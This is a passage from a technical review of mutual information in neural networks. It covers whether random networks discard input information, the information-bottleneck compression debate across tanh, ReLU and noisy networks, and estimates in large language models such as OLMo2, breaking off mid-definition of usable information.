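The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested in a LessWrong post, *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (johnswentworth, 2023), that a randomly initialised network "throws out approximately-all information by default". On this view, training has to build every long-range channel piece by piece, and so builds only those that match long-range patterns in the world. He offered the claim as an intuitive hypothesis and did not defend it in detail.

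Erik Jenner objected in the comments that counterexamples are easy to construct. For example, a random network whose layers all have the same width and an invertible activation function, such as tanh, loses no information. Jenner wasn't sure whether ReLU units would change this, but thought it would be strange if the choice between ReLU and tanh determined whether information is lost.

ReLU changes the exact result. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved that a wide random ReLU layer without biases distinguishes every pair of inputs only if the ratio of outputs to inputs exceeds a sharp threshold. The threshold lies between 4 and 7, and is near 6.698 according to numerical calculations. This is because a layer with d inputs needs at least d active units in every input direction, and the worst direction activates far fewer than the usual half.

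For small input noise σ, a random ReLU layer as wide as its input keeps roughly half of the information about the input. About half its units are active for a typical input, so about half of the input's directions get through, and the information grows like the number of these directions times ln(1/σ). Further random layers of the same width barely reduce the number of directions that get through.

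Transformers also contradict the literal hypothesis. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the final state of an untrained language model identifies the prompt with probability one. But *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes how untrained attention layers can map all tokens to nearly the same representation unless the residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it unchanged, are strong enough. When that happens, even weak noise in the representation would hide the small differences that remain. Weak noise would also hide the differences in the ten-layer example with σ_w² = 0.5, where Wentworth's claim is right, but not in the one with σ_w² = 1, where it is wrong. How much information survives therefore depends on the noise and the initial weights.

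### If the weights are unknown

Wentworth accepted Jenner's objection for the simplest way of looking at networks, but said mutual information might still work if one treats the weights as unknown. He doubted anyone could compute it, though.

In an untrained fully connected network with Gaussian weights, rotating the input and applying the opposite rotation to the first weight matrix leaves the output unchanged, and the new matrix is exactly as probable as the old one. Someone who doesn't know the weights can therefore learn nothing from T except the length of the input vector. With d independent Gaussian inputs and a noiseless first layer of k units, this amounts to about ½ ln(1 + k/d) nats. When k = d, the whole layer provides 0.35 nats, however large d is, and by the data processing inequality no later layer can contain more information about the input.

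So Wentworth's hypothesis is true of these networks under his revised definition. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi found something similar after training in *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019). They averaged over the random initial weights of infinitely wide networks, and the information between input and output stayed finite and small, even after unlimited training. Their estimates could not exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and in their main test the output was a single number.

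This definition can't distinguish discarding information from scrambling it. A random rotation loses nothing, but an observer who doesn't know the rotation learns only the input's length. The weights of a network's later layers are also fixed across inputs, and gradient descent adjusts them using the actual activations, so it isn't clear that the observer's ignorance affects what the network has to learn.

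Relations between inputs survive averaging over the random weights, because every input passes through the same unknown weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that after this averaging, different units in an infinitely wide layer share no information, but one unit's responses to two inputs do share information. Caesar finds that, along the edge of chaos, the information about how similar two inputs are stays constant until the network has compressed their differences by about one nat.

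### A measurement on GPT-2

A commenter called MadHatter tried to test the hypothesis on a transformer by running text through the trained GPT-2 small, which served as a stand-in for knowledge of the world, and through an untrained model of the same size. MadHatter treated the activations of both as Gaussian and applied the covariance formula. The result was 142 at the input to the first block and 98 after the last, presumably in nats, which seemed high for a network that discards nearly everything.

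MadHatter then noticed that the numbers fell as the sample grew, though they seemed to level off above zero. The bias of the covariance formula would cause such a fall. With 4,000 independent samples, the formula would give about 92 nats for two unrelated sets of 768 activations. The comment doesn't give the sample size, so we can't subtract the bias. The code probably also has an error, because the values before and after the attention step of each block agree to the last printed digit.

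An unbiased version of the measurement would not answer the question either. The final states of both models are functions of the same prompt, and each state identifies that prompt, so the exact mutual information between them equals the prompt's entropy. The covariance formula measures only the linear part of this information. The measurement also compares the untrained model with a trained one, whereas Wentworth's claim is about the untrained model and its own input.

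MadHatter's other measurement is closer to that claim. It examined the Jacobian from the first to the last residual stream (the running vector that each block adds to), apparently in the untrained model. Many singular values were close to zero, and many others were not much smaller than the largest, so the network passed on changes in some directions and nearly erased changes in others. MadHatter plotted these values for only two pairs of token positions. The linear-layer formula would convert such a spectrum into an amount of information in nats for any chosen σ and β, but nobody in the discussion did that calculation.

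## Does training make hidden layers lose information about the input?

The answer depends on the noise assumed, because the same change in the weights can lower the information under one assumption and raise it under another. The dispute began when Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded, from an experiment with 4,096 input patterns, that training has two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gain information about both the input and the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby linked compression to generalisation (good performance on data outside the training set). They argued that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) causes compression because it computes each update from a random batch of examples, and this randomness gradually removes information that isn't needed to predict the label.

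They trained their small tanh network 50 times and estimated the information by binning. The network's layers have 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units from input to output. They plotted each layer in the information plane, with its information about the input on one axis and about the label on the other. They added no noise to the network or the calculation. In the main experiments that followed, researchers added noise to the hidden layers, or assumed it was there, and left the input clean, so S and X are the same variable.

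### Changing the activation function

Saxe and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and divided the range between the smallest and largest activation into 100 bins. With these changes, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

The contrast between tanh and ReLU layers did not depend on binning. With the pairwise-distance estimate and an assumed noise variance of 0.1, the tanh layers still compressed, though less than under binning, and the ReLU layers did not. Nearest-neighbour estimates of the layers' entropy gave the same contrast. Softsign, which flattens at both ends like tanh but more slowly, compressed modestly, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, did not compress. On handwritten digits, a tanh network with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units compressed. In the ReLU version,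 only the output layer compressed, and its sigmoid units also flatten at both ends. Each digit network was trained only once.

Saxe and colleagues attribute the difference between tanh and ReLU networks to the growth of the weights. A tanh network that starts with small weights can compute only approximately linear functions. To learn anything else, it needs larger weights, which push many activations into the bins near −1 and 1. A ReLU unit is flat only on one side. If its input is Gaussian with mean zero, half the inputs fall in the bin at zero, and the other half spread over more bins as the weights grow. Weight growth therefore raises the binned information in the ReLU network, while it lowers it in the tanh network.

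To avoid relying on an estimator, they also studied linear networks, where the information has an exact formula. A random linear "teacher" network generated data with equal amounts of signal and noise in its outputs, and a "student" network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units learned to imitate it. With noise of β = 1 assumed in the hidden layer, the layer's information about the input rose during training and never fell, and the student generalised well.

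### Does the randomness of SGD cause compression?

In the proposed mechanism, the gradients early in training have a large average over batches compared with their scatter, and the weights drift steadily. Later the scatter dominates and the weights diffuse. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that diffusion spreads the weights over all settings with low training error, and that weights drawn from this spread maximise H(S|T), the uncertainty about the input S that remains once the layer T is known. Since H(S) is fixed, this minimises the information T carries about S.

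Saxe and colleagues object to the last step. H(S|T) describes how well a layer distinguishes inputs in one network with fixed weights, while the spread of the weights describes how training runs differ from one another. A wide spread therefore gives no reason to expect any particular network to confuse its inputs.

Their experiment supports the objection. Full-batch gradient descent computes every update from the whole training set, so its updates contain no randomness. Tanh networks trained this way compressed about as much as those trained with SGD, and ReLU networks compressed under neither method. The gradients still changed from drift to diffusion in all the networks they examined, including those that didn't compress. Compression in these networks therefore doesn't require random updates, and the change in the gradients doesn't guarantee that it will occur.

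Their work gives some support to the idea that a network should forget useless details. In another linear task, 30 inputs affected the target and 70 did not. The information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the information about the whole input kept rising, so a curve of total information can fail to show selective forgetting. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase.

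The original authors disputed the critics' estimation method in the public review of the critics' paper, according to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022). That study used variational estimates and reported both phases.

### Noise inside the network

Both sides had measured networks without noise. Goldfeld and colleagues trained the same small network with Gaussian noise added to every hidden unit, then used their sample propagation estimator to estimate the mutual information between the input and the hidden layers. The table shows three versions of the network.

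| Network | β | Test accuracy | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.005 | 97% | Rises, then falls |
| tanh, weights held near orthonormal | 0.005 | 98% | Small early fluctuations, no later fall |
| linear | 0.01 | 89% | Falls |

So compression can be real, and not only an effect of rounding. In the first network, the information in the three-unit last hidden layer rose during the first few dozen epochs as the activations spread out along a curve. Around epoch 80 the activations began to cluster, and the information dropped. It dropped further as the tanh units saturated and pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations.

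In the second network, an extra step after each update pulled the weights towards an orthonormal matrix, whose singular values are all 1. This kept the weights from growing. Most units did not saturate, the activations formed no tight clusters, and the information no longer fell later in training. The linear network has no saturating units, but its information still fell as its activations formed several clusters and it projected the input onto fewer dimensions.

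In the first network, the distances between activations of inputs with the same label also shrank during training, from the third layer onwards. In the orthonormal network, these activations didn't form tight groups. Goldfeld and colleagues also computed the binned entropy of the noisy layers, with bins ten times as wide as the noise. The binned entropy differed in value from the mutual information, but the two rose and fell at about the same times.

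The noisy ReLU network again behaved differently, showing almost no compression. The authors attribute this to two effects that roughly cancelled. Inputs that turn a unit off are all mapped to zero, which lowers the information, while the activations of inputs that turn it on can spread out without limit, which raises it.

But compression can occur even when the activation function is flat on only one side, or nowhere. In a two-neuron example, Goldfeld and colleagues used a leaky ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and divides negative ones by ten. The inputs were the numbers 1 to 8, with one label for the first four and another for the last four. Training moved the last four to the negative side, where the gaps between them shrank tenfold and became hard to distinguish under the noise, so the mutual information fell even though no part of a leaky ReLU is flat. They chose the starting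 weights to make the effect visible, so the example shows that such compression is possible, not that it is common.

### How clustering lowers the information

A single tanh neuron shows the process in full. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one on four inputs, with noise of β = 0.01. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 had the label −1, and the input 3 had the label 1. The learned offset was about −2.3 times the weight w, so the neuron's output is

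T = tanh(w(S − 2.3)) + βZ.

1. At w = 0, all four inputs give the same output apart from noise, and the information is zero.
2. At w = 0.5, the noiseless outputs are −0.99, −0.93, −0.57 and 0.34. The closest two are six noise widths apart, so T almost always identifies the input. The information is 1.38 nats, just below the maximum of ln 4.
3. At w = 1, the inputs −3 and −1 give outputs only 0.3 noise widths apart and have effectively merged. T can distinguish three groups, and the information is 1.04 nats.
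4. At w = 3, all three inputs with the label −1 lie within a tenth of a noise width of each other. Only two groups remain, with probabilities of three quarters and one quarter, and the information is 0.56 nats.

From the second step on, the information about the input falls while the gap between the two classes widens, as the information bottleneck theory predicts. But the fall doesn't require random updates, and it depends on β. Without noise, the three merged outputs would still be different numbers.

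### The noise level can reverse the trend

Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the single-neuron calculation with larger noise. The three inputs with the label −1 were then indistinguishable at every weight, so merging them could not lose any information. The only remaining effect was the growing gap between the classes, so the information rose throughout training. The next table shows this in nats for the same neuron and three weights. The last column replaces the layer's noise with input noise.

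| Weight w | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | Input noise only, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 1.39 |

Training cuts the information a hidden layer carries about the input by more than half when the layer has a little noise, and doubles it when the layer has a lot. With noise only in the input, the information doesn't change, because tanh is invertible and squeezes both the signal and the noise. Adding layer noise with β = 0.01 to the input noise makes the information fall again.

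The full network showed the same dependence on noise. When Goldfeld and colleagues trained the 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 tanh network with much larger noise, its units still saturated and its activations still clustered, but the information hardly fell. A flat or rising information curve is therefore evidence against clustering only if the noise is small compared with the distances inside the clusters.

The same reversal can happen in linear layers. Suppose training changes a layer's two singular values from 0.5 and 0.5 to 2 and 0.005, which strengthens one direction and nearly erases the other. For inputs of variance 1, the linear-layer formula gives the following values in nats.

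| Noise | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Representation noise, β = 0.01 | 7.82 | 5.41 |
| Representation noise, β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Input noise only, σ = 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

This may partly explain why the linear network of Goldfeld and colleagues, with β = 0.01, lost information while that of Saxe and colleagues, with β = 1, gained it. Saxe and colleagues' inputs had a standard deviation of only 0.1, a tenth of the noise's, so a layer with ordinary starting weights held almost no information to lose. The two groups also used different data and tasks, so the noise level is probably not the whole explanation.

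In the original tanh network, the first hidden layer holds exactly as much information under input noise alone as the weighted sums of inputs that enter it, because tanh is reversible. That amount depends only on which 10-dimensional subspace of the 12-dimensional input space the weights select. Training can change the information only by changing that subspace, not by enlarging the weights or saturating the units, so the cause of compression that Saxe and colleagues identified cannot operate in this layer. Saturation can matter in deeper layers, because each weight matrix there combines outputs that tanh has already distorted.

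### Larger networks

Most of these experiments used tiny networks because the estimators need them. Three groups tried to go further, each giving up something different.

In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié and colleagues trained only the singular values of the weight matrices in most layers, because their replica formula needs the matrices to keep their initial random rotations. They trained and tested the networks without noise, and assumed noise of variance 10⁻⁵ just before the activation function when calculating the information.

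The first experiment used a linear student with 1,500 units per layer, and the student's information about the input kept rising while it generalised well. This agrees with Saxe and colleagues' result, at a far lower noise level. A layer loses information only if training weakens or merges some directions, and here any such loss was evidently smaller than the gain from the directions that grew.

Their nonlinear experiment gave the opposite result. They generated 500-dimensional inputs from 100 hidden Gaussian variables plus a little noise, and the label was the sign of the first hidden variable. They trained two networks to predict this label, one with ReLU and one with hardtanh, each with linear layers between the nonlinear ones. The ReLU network reached 99.1 per cent test accuracy and the hardtanh network reached 99.6 per cent. In both networks, the mutual information between the input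 and every hidden layer rose at first, briefly for ReLU and for longer with hardtanh, and then fell.

This is direct evidence against the view that ReLU networks never compress. The task may partly explain the compression, since 99 of the 100 hidden variables were irrelevant to the label. Deeper layers did not compress more than earlier ones, contrary to what the original theory suggests. The main uncertainty is whether the formula holds for trained nonlinear networks, which nobody has proved. Gabrié and colleagues checked it against exact results for linear networks during training, found a small error that shrank with width, and assumed that the formula also holds for nonlinear networks.

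### Noise from dropout

Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, studied dropout as a source of noise that people already use. Dropout multiplies each activation by a random number, usually 0 or 1, during training to reduce overfitting. They proved that when the numbers are 0 or 1, the mutual information between a continuous input and the layer is still infinite under the same conditions as in a deterministic network. With some probability the numbers are all 1, and the layer then contains all the information that the deterministic layer would.

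Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance σ_d², which makes the mutual information finite under mild conditions. If m is a unit's activation before the noise, the output has standard deviation σ_d|m|, so larger activations get more noise. Given the input, each unit's output has entropy ln(|m|σ_d√(2πe)). Adilova and colleagues averaged this over the data to get h(T|S). To estimate h(T), they placed a Gaussian with these input-dependent variances on each activation vector and used Monte Carlo sampling, much as the sample propagation method does.

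This kind of noise avoids one of the main problems with a fixed β. If training multiplies a unit's activations by ten, it also multiplies the noise by ten, so weight growth alone can't change the information. When σ_d is small, dropout acts like fixed noise on the logarithm of the activation, so compression means the ratios between activations have moved closer to 1.

They measured one layer near the output in each of three networks:

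- **LeNet**, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, with 99 per cent accuracy.
- **A fully connected network** for the same digits, with softplus units and 97 per cent accuracy.
- **ResNet18** on CIFAR-10, with an added layer of 128 units before the output and 94 per cent accuracy.

Their estimator showed all three losing a substantial amount of information about the input during training. Binning the same layers showed no compression at any bin size they tried. Adilova and colleagues suggest that either the loss is not due to clustering alone or binning had too few samples. The second explanation is very plausible for a layer of 128 units, where binned estimates tend to stay at the logarithm of the number of examples whatever the network does.

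There is also reason to doubt the authors' own curves. Plug-in estimates cannot exceed ln n here either, which is 11.0 nats for the 60,000 training images of digits. Yet the authors describe their estimates as often orders of magnitude larger than the information about the label, which is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Any estimate above 11 nats would have to come from something other than the entropy of that mixture, such as scoring examples that are not among its centres. This would affect the height of the curves and could also affect their shape.

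The same group tested information dropout, a method that learns how much noise to apply and adds a penalty on the information to the training loss. Because this loss rewards compression, a fall in information in these networks is weak evidence about ordinary training. With a mild penalty, the information in a large convolutional network first rose and then fell. In a version with a quarter of the filters, it rose to the large network's final level without falling. The penalty appears to determine the final amount of information, and network size appears to determine whether training approaches that amount from above or below.

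### Compressing before estimating

Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, studied a convolutional network for digits with leaky ReLU units and a little Gaussian dropout after each layer. They reduced each image to four numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code, and reduced each layer's activations to their four main principal components. They then applied the weighted nearest-neighbour entropy estimator to these short vectors. This estimator was the most accurate of those they compared in tests on synthetic images with known mutual information.

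They found no clear large-scale compression phase. The information rose and fell several times, and the number of rises and falls seemed to differ between layers. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training loss, so they suggested that the phases correspond to different regimes of learning. They present this as a tentative observation from one network.

Four dimensions is a severe limit. Butakov and colleagues cite an estimate that these digit images vary in 12 or 13 dimensions, and they prove that even the linear reduction with the lowest reconstruction error can discard any amount of mutual information. As the network trains, a direction that carries information can also move into or out of the top four principal components as its variance grows or shrinks, which raises or lowers the estimate even if the layer keeps the same information. This could explain some of the reported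 phases.

### Why the published results disagree

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed 20 studies that tracked information during classifier training. Six found compression, five found none, and nine had mixed results. The studies differed in architecture, activation function, training method, dataset and estimator, often all at once, so the counts are weak evidence of how common compression is, but they do show that the original result doesn't generalise. Chelombiev and colleagues also saw compression early or late in training, depending on the starting weights.

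Geiger argues that most of the curves show the geometry of the activations. Suppose 512 activations form four tight clusters, one for each of four equally common classes. If each cluster fits into its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits, the entropy of the label. If the bins are so wide that all four clusters share one, the estimate is 0 bits. If the bins are so narrow that every point has its own, the estimate is 9 bits, or log₂ 512. Only the bin width differs between these three cases. Halving all the activations has the same effect as doubling the bin width, so the estimate can also fall when a layer's activations shrink without clustering.

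The same reasoning applies to fixed Gaussian noise, where β takes the place of the bin width. Binning, the pairwise-distance estimate and the sample propagation estimator all find compression in the small tanh network, but all three measure how many activations one can tell apart at a fixed scale. They would agree even if that scale were irrelevant to how the network works. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the activations cluster, but weaker evidence that the network has discarded information about the input.

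Fixed scales also hide clustering in wide layers. In the 128-unit layer whose binned entropy stayed at its maximum, Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned entropies of most individual units fell by at least 0.002 nats per epoch on average, or about a quarter of a nat over 128 epochs. Distances also showed clustering in the fully connected layers, which after one epoch had already separated distances within classes from distances between classes. The convolutional layers had barely changed the overlap between the two. Geiger similarly concludes from the wider literature that convolutional layers appear to map different examples in the dataset to different activations at every stage of training.

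*Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (Armano, 2025), a position article without new experiments, still describes the compression claim as controversial and states that Goldfeld and colleagues showed that compression may be a consequence of the stochastic search. In fact, they attribute compression to clustering, and experiments with full-batch training are evidence that the randomness of SGD isn't necessary for it.

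The result that holds across estimators is limited to small networks whose activation functions saturate at both ends. These networks usually lose information about the input during training if the noise or bins have a small fixed size and the weights are free to grow. Keeping the weights near orthonormal prevents this loss. Results for ReLU networks are inconsistent. Binning and fixed noise mostly show no information loss, but the replica formula showed it in a network with constrained weights. Claims about information loss under input noise alone need their own measurements, because the usual mechanism depends on noise in the layer.

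### Does compression help a network generalise?

The idea has a theoretical basis. Geiger cites a result for inputs with finitely many values that uses an estimate of the information between the input and a layer to set an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. A small amount of information then guarantees a small gap. But a network that keeps a lot of information may still have a small gap, because the result gives only an upper limit.

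Experiments have produced every combination. In the work of Saxe and colleagues, ReLU networks and linear networks generalised well without compressing. Their tanh networks compressed and generalised well on the full task, but when the authors trained them on only 30 per cent of the data, they overfitted while compression continued. A linear network that overfitted badly followed much the same path, as far as its information about the input was concerned, as one that did not. (The paper gives 100 inputs and 100 training examples for both linear networks, although the theory it relies on predicts the worst overfitting at exactly that ratio, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

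Goldfeld and colleagues found the same separation between compression and generalisation in a noisy network, where the information is well defined. In the tanh network that compressed, test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 and kept rising until the end of training, while the fourth and fifth layers were losing information. In the network with near-orthonormal weights, the information did not fall and test performance did not deteriorate. Gabrié and colleagues saw no clear link either. Two layers of their hardtanh network did not compress at first, and this did not delay generalisation.

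Six of the studies in Geiger's review argue against a causal link between compression and generalisation, and only a few argue for one. He concludes that the evidence against a link is more convincing, and that a good representation need not be minimal, meaning it can keep information the label doesn't require. The claim that compression isn't necessary for generalisation is well supported, since many networks generalise without measurable compression. Compression isn't sufficient either, because some networks compress and overfit.

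It is harder to say whether compression ever helps, because the interventions change several things at once. Pulling the weights towards an orthonormal matrix removes compression, but it also limits how sharply the network can respond to small changes in its input, which alone could improve generalisation. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Information dropout comes closest to a direct intervention, because it penalises the information itself. When Adilova and colleagues raised the weight of the penalty from 3 to 20, the layer held less information about the input, test error was 5 per cent higher and training error was 10 per cent higher. The stronger penalty had removed information that the network needed even to fit its training data.

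## What can be measured in today's large networks?

The layers in the compression experiments had between 2 and 1,500 units, and the estimates for them were already hard to trust. OLMo2 32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, has 64 layers of 5,120 units. Binning such a layer with 50 bins per unit would take 50 times the memory of the activations, and nearly every activation vector would get its own cell. The plug-in estimator also fails, because from 10,000 texts it can't return more than ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, whereas a text of 512 tokens with 2 nats of entropy per token contains about 1,000 nats.

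Gaussian noise also doesn't apply naturally to text, because a token is one item from a fixed vocabulary and can't be perturbed slightly. One can add the noise to the embeddings instead, but S still takes only as many values as there are token sequences. For small σ, the noise almost never makes one embedding look like another, so I(S;X) nearly equals the entropy of the text. It falls noticeably only when σ is a sizeable fraction of the distance between embeddings.

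The studies of large networks below make the mutual information finite without adding Gaussian noise. The method each one uses determines how to interpret its results.

### Language-model pretraining as compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, compare a language model to an MP3 encoder, which keeps the parts of a signal that matter for its purpose and drops the rest. They followed the OLMo2 models through pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Their estimator is a soft version of binning:

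1. Rescale each activation vector to length one, so that only its direction counts.
2. Draw 100 reference directions at random and keep them fixed.
3. Take the cosine between the activation and each reference, divide by a temperature ε, and apply softmax, which turns the 100 results into probabilities that favour the nearest references.
4. Average these probabilities over all activations in a layer, and compute the entropy of the average.
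5. Do the same for the activations of each token separately, and average the resulting entropies, weighting each token by its frequency.
6. Subtract the result of step 5 from that of step 4, divide by ln 100, and average over the layers.

The result lies between 0 and 1. The temperature is roughly 1/√(2d ln 100) for a layer of d units. Cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so dividing them by the temperature gives a standard deviation of about 3 at any width, which makes wide and narrow models comparable.

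Conklin and colleagues don't claim to estimate the true entropy of a layer, but their number has an exact meaning. Let J be one of the 100 references, picked at random using the probabilities from step 3. With enough data, the difference in step 6 is the Shannon information between the token and J. The softmax acts as the noise, and ε plays the same role as β. Because J depends on the token only through the activation, the data processing inequality makes this a lower bound on the layer's information about the token.

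This estimate is a very loose bound on I(S;T), so it serves as a proxy. It cannot exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and the references respond to at most 100 of the 5,120 directions. The highest value that any finished open-weight model reached for its input tokens was 0.15 of that maximum, or about 0.7 nats.

### What happens during pretraining

Conklin and colleagues plot the information about the current token against the information about the next one. In the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, both rise early in pretraining. Then, as the training loss begins to flatten, the information about the current token starts to fall slowly while the information about the next token holds steady. The 32B model follows the same path. The 1B model completes the rise, but then oscillates and drifts slowly away from the line where the two quantities are equal.

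They treat that line as the information bottleneck's limit on compression and call the ratio of the two quantities "optimality". The data processing inequality gives such a limit when the input is the whole preceding text, but not when the input is only the current token, because a layer can also carry information about the next token from earlier words. A model could therefore lie above the line even with no estimation error.

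Conditioning on longer contexts is difficult because few long passages occur twice, so the study uses sequences of at most four tokens. At widths of three and four, the information about the preceding tokens and the information about the following tokens decrease together late in training, and models lie closer to the line than they do for single tokens. The paper attributes this to preceding and following text having nearly the same distribution, but sparse data would produce the same pattern. If a sequence occurs only once in the sample, its conditional entropy comes from a single activation. If every sequence occurred once, the input and output information would be equal, and the ratio would be 1 for any model, trained or not. The paper describes its four-token estimates as noisy and relies on sequences of up to three tokens, whose estimates settle by about 5,000 texts.

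Weighting tokens by frequency matters because a few common tokens make up much of any text. Suppose common tokens account for half the text and each lowers the entropy by 0.05, while the many thousands of rare ones each lower it by 0.15. The mutual information is the weighted average, 0.10, whereas the plain average over distinct tokens is almost 0.15. The plain average also gives most of its weight to the tokens with the fewest examples, where the estimates are worst. Conklin and colleagues computed both for all three model sizes and found the same rise followed by compression. The pattern also held when they used 50 references instead of 100, and when they used instructions or exam questions instead of web pages.

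Other model families fit this pattern less well. SmolLM2 1.7B compressed but did not approach the line, despite training on 11 trillion tokens. Pythia 1.4B, trained on about 0.3 trillion, went through both phases, while the larger Pythia 6.9B was still gaining information at the end of training. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model compresses. One proposed explanation is that the amount of training data relative to the number of parameters matters, which is plausible but based on only a handful of models.

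### The link to performance

Conklin and colleagues compared their estimates for 47 finished models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Quantity | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of next to current | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

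The last row measures how well the activations separate answers that raters preferred from answers they rejected. This measure has the strongest correlation, but raters also tended to prefer correct answers, so it partly measures whether a model can recognise a correct answer. The ratio did not predict scores on the test of following precise instructions (correlation 0.07).

These are correlations across models that differ in age, data and training recipe. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so the 47 models provide fewer independent observations than the reported significance levels assume. The estimates were computed on general web text rather than on the benchmarks, which rules out the simplest form of circularity.

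### Recovering tokens from a language model

In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) define a model's understanding as the mutual information between a sentence and its representation, but they measure how many of the sentence's tokens a linear decoder can recover. For each of seven models, they trained a decoder on encyclopedia text and tested it on news, reviews, questions and machine-written answers.

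Token recovery worked best on RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT, which process a whole text at once. On news articles, their token F1 scores (overlap between original and recovered tokens, with 1 for a perfect match) were 0.88 and 0.89. Five models that process text from left to right scored between 0.71 and 0.82. In one of these, OPT, recovery improved up to the middle layers and then worsened, which Wang and colleagues describe as forgetting.

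They convert recovery into information with Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain a token can remain if a decoder guesses it correctly with probability P. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens their bound is

average information per token ≥ P ln(|V| − 1) − H_b(P),

where H_b(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. For P = 0.78 and 32,000 tokens this gives 7.6 nats. The formula assumes that all tokens are equally common, which is far from true. If the real entropy of a token is 7 nats, then 7.6 is impossible, and the corrected bound is 4.2. Moving from tokens to whole sentences weakens it again, because neighbouring tokens are partly redundant. With 2 nats of new entropy per token in context, the sentence bound becomes negative and so carries no content.

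The scores are therefore a poor proxy for Shannon information when comparing these architectures. RoBERTa and DistilBERT learned by filling in masked words, so their last layers had to make the word at each position easy to decode. A left-to-right model learns to predict the next word, which does not require keeping the current one linearly decodable. This difference in training explains the gap in scores at least as well as the ability to see context on both sides, which Wang and colleagues credit.

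They also fine-tuned three models to make tokens easier to recover, and scores on other tasks rose. OPT's accuracy at classifying news went from 70.6 to 76.0 per cent. They compared the fine-tuned models only with the originals, so some other fine-tuning on the same text might have helped as much.

### Kernel estimates for VGG16

Large image networks have the same problem of width. In *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy*, Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2023) studied VGG16, a 16-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 without estimating probability densities. For a batch of 100 images, they compute the similarity of each pair of activations as exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ is the kernel width, and divide the resulting 100 × 100 matrix by 100. The entropy is −Σ λ log₂ λ over the matrix's eigenvalues λ. If all 100 activations coincide, one eigenvalue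 is 1 and the entropy is zero. If all are far apart relative to σ, every eigenvalue is 0.01 and the entropy is 6.64 bits. Multiplying the matrices of two layers entry by entry gives a joint entropy, which they use to compute an analogue of mutual information.

Several layers gained and then lost information about the input on the training images, but only the output layer clearly lost any on the test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, stopping after five checks without improvement in validation accuracy would have ended training before several layers began to lose information, or compress. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that compression may be linked to overfitting, but note that very large networks sometimes improve with longer training.

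Their quantity is a proxy for mutual information. On 100-dimensional Gaussian data it correlated with the exact information at about 0.99, but the values differed. The kernel width sets a precision scale, as β does, and they refit it during training so that the similarities match the class labels as closely as possible. A fall in the estimate can therefore come from a change in the kernel width as well as from a change in the layer. In the small tanh networks, changing β alone was enough to reverse the trend.

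The estimates obeyed the data processing inequality in all but one layer of VGG16, whose layers have up to 512 channels. This improves on an earlier matrix-based method, which violated the inequality when *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* applied it to the same architecture.

### The invertibility objection

All of these curves change during training, but for left-to-right language models the exact mutual information stays equal to the entropy of the prompt, by the injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues.

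The main objection to using Shannon information for networks is that it depends only on which inputs a layer maps to the same output, not on how hard it is to recover information about the input from that output. I(S;T) would be the same whether an invertible network scrambled its input or sorted it by meaning.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built SipIt, a method that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. It shows the gap between the information present in those states and the information that is accessible. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then moves to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials. Using gradients to guide the search, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds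 each on average.

Given only the final state, the same prompt is still the only one that fits, but there are about 10⁹⁴ candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the easier problem as having one correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the difficulty into the definition. Choose a family V of predictors, for example all linear ones. Let H_V(S) be the lowest average surprise (the average of −ln of the probability given to the true value) that any member of V achieves when predicting S without help. Let H_V(S|T) be the lowest it achieves when it sees T. The usable information, or V-information, is

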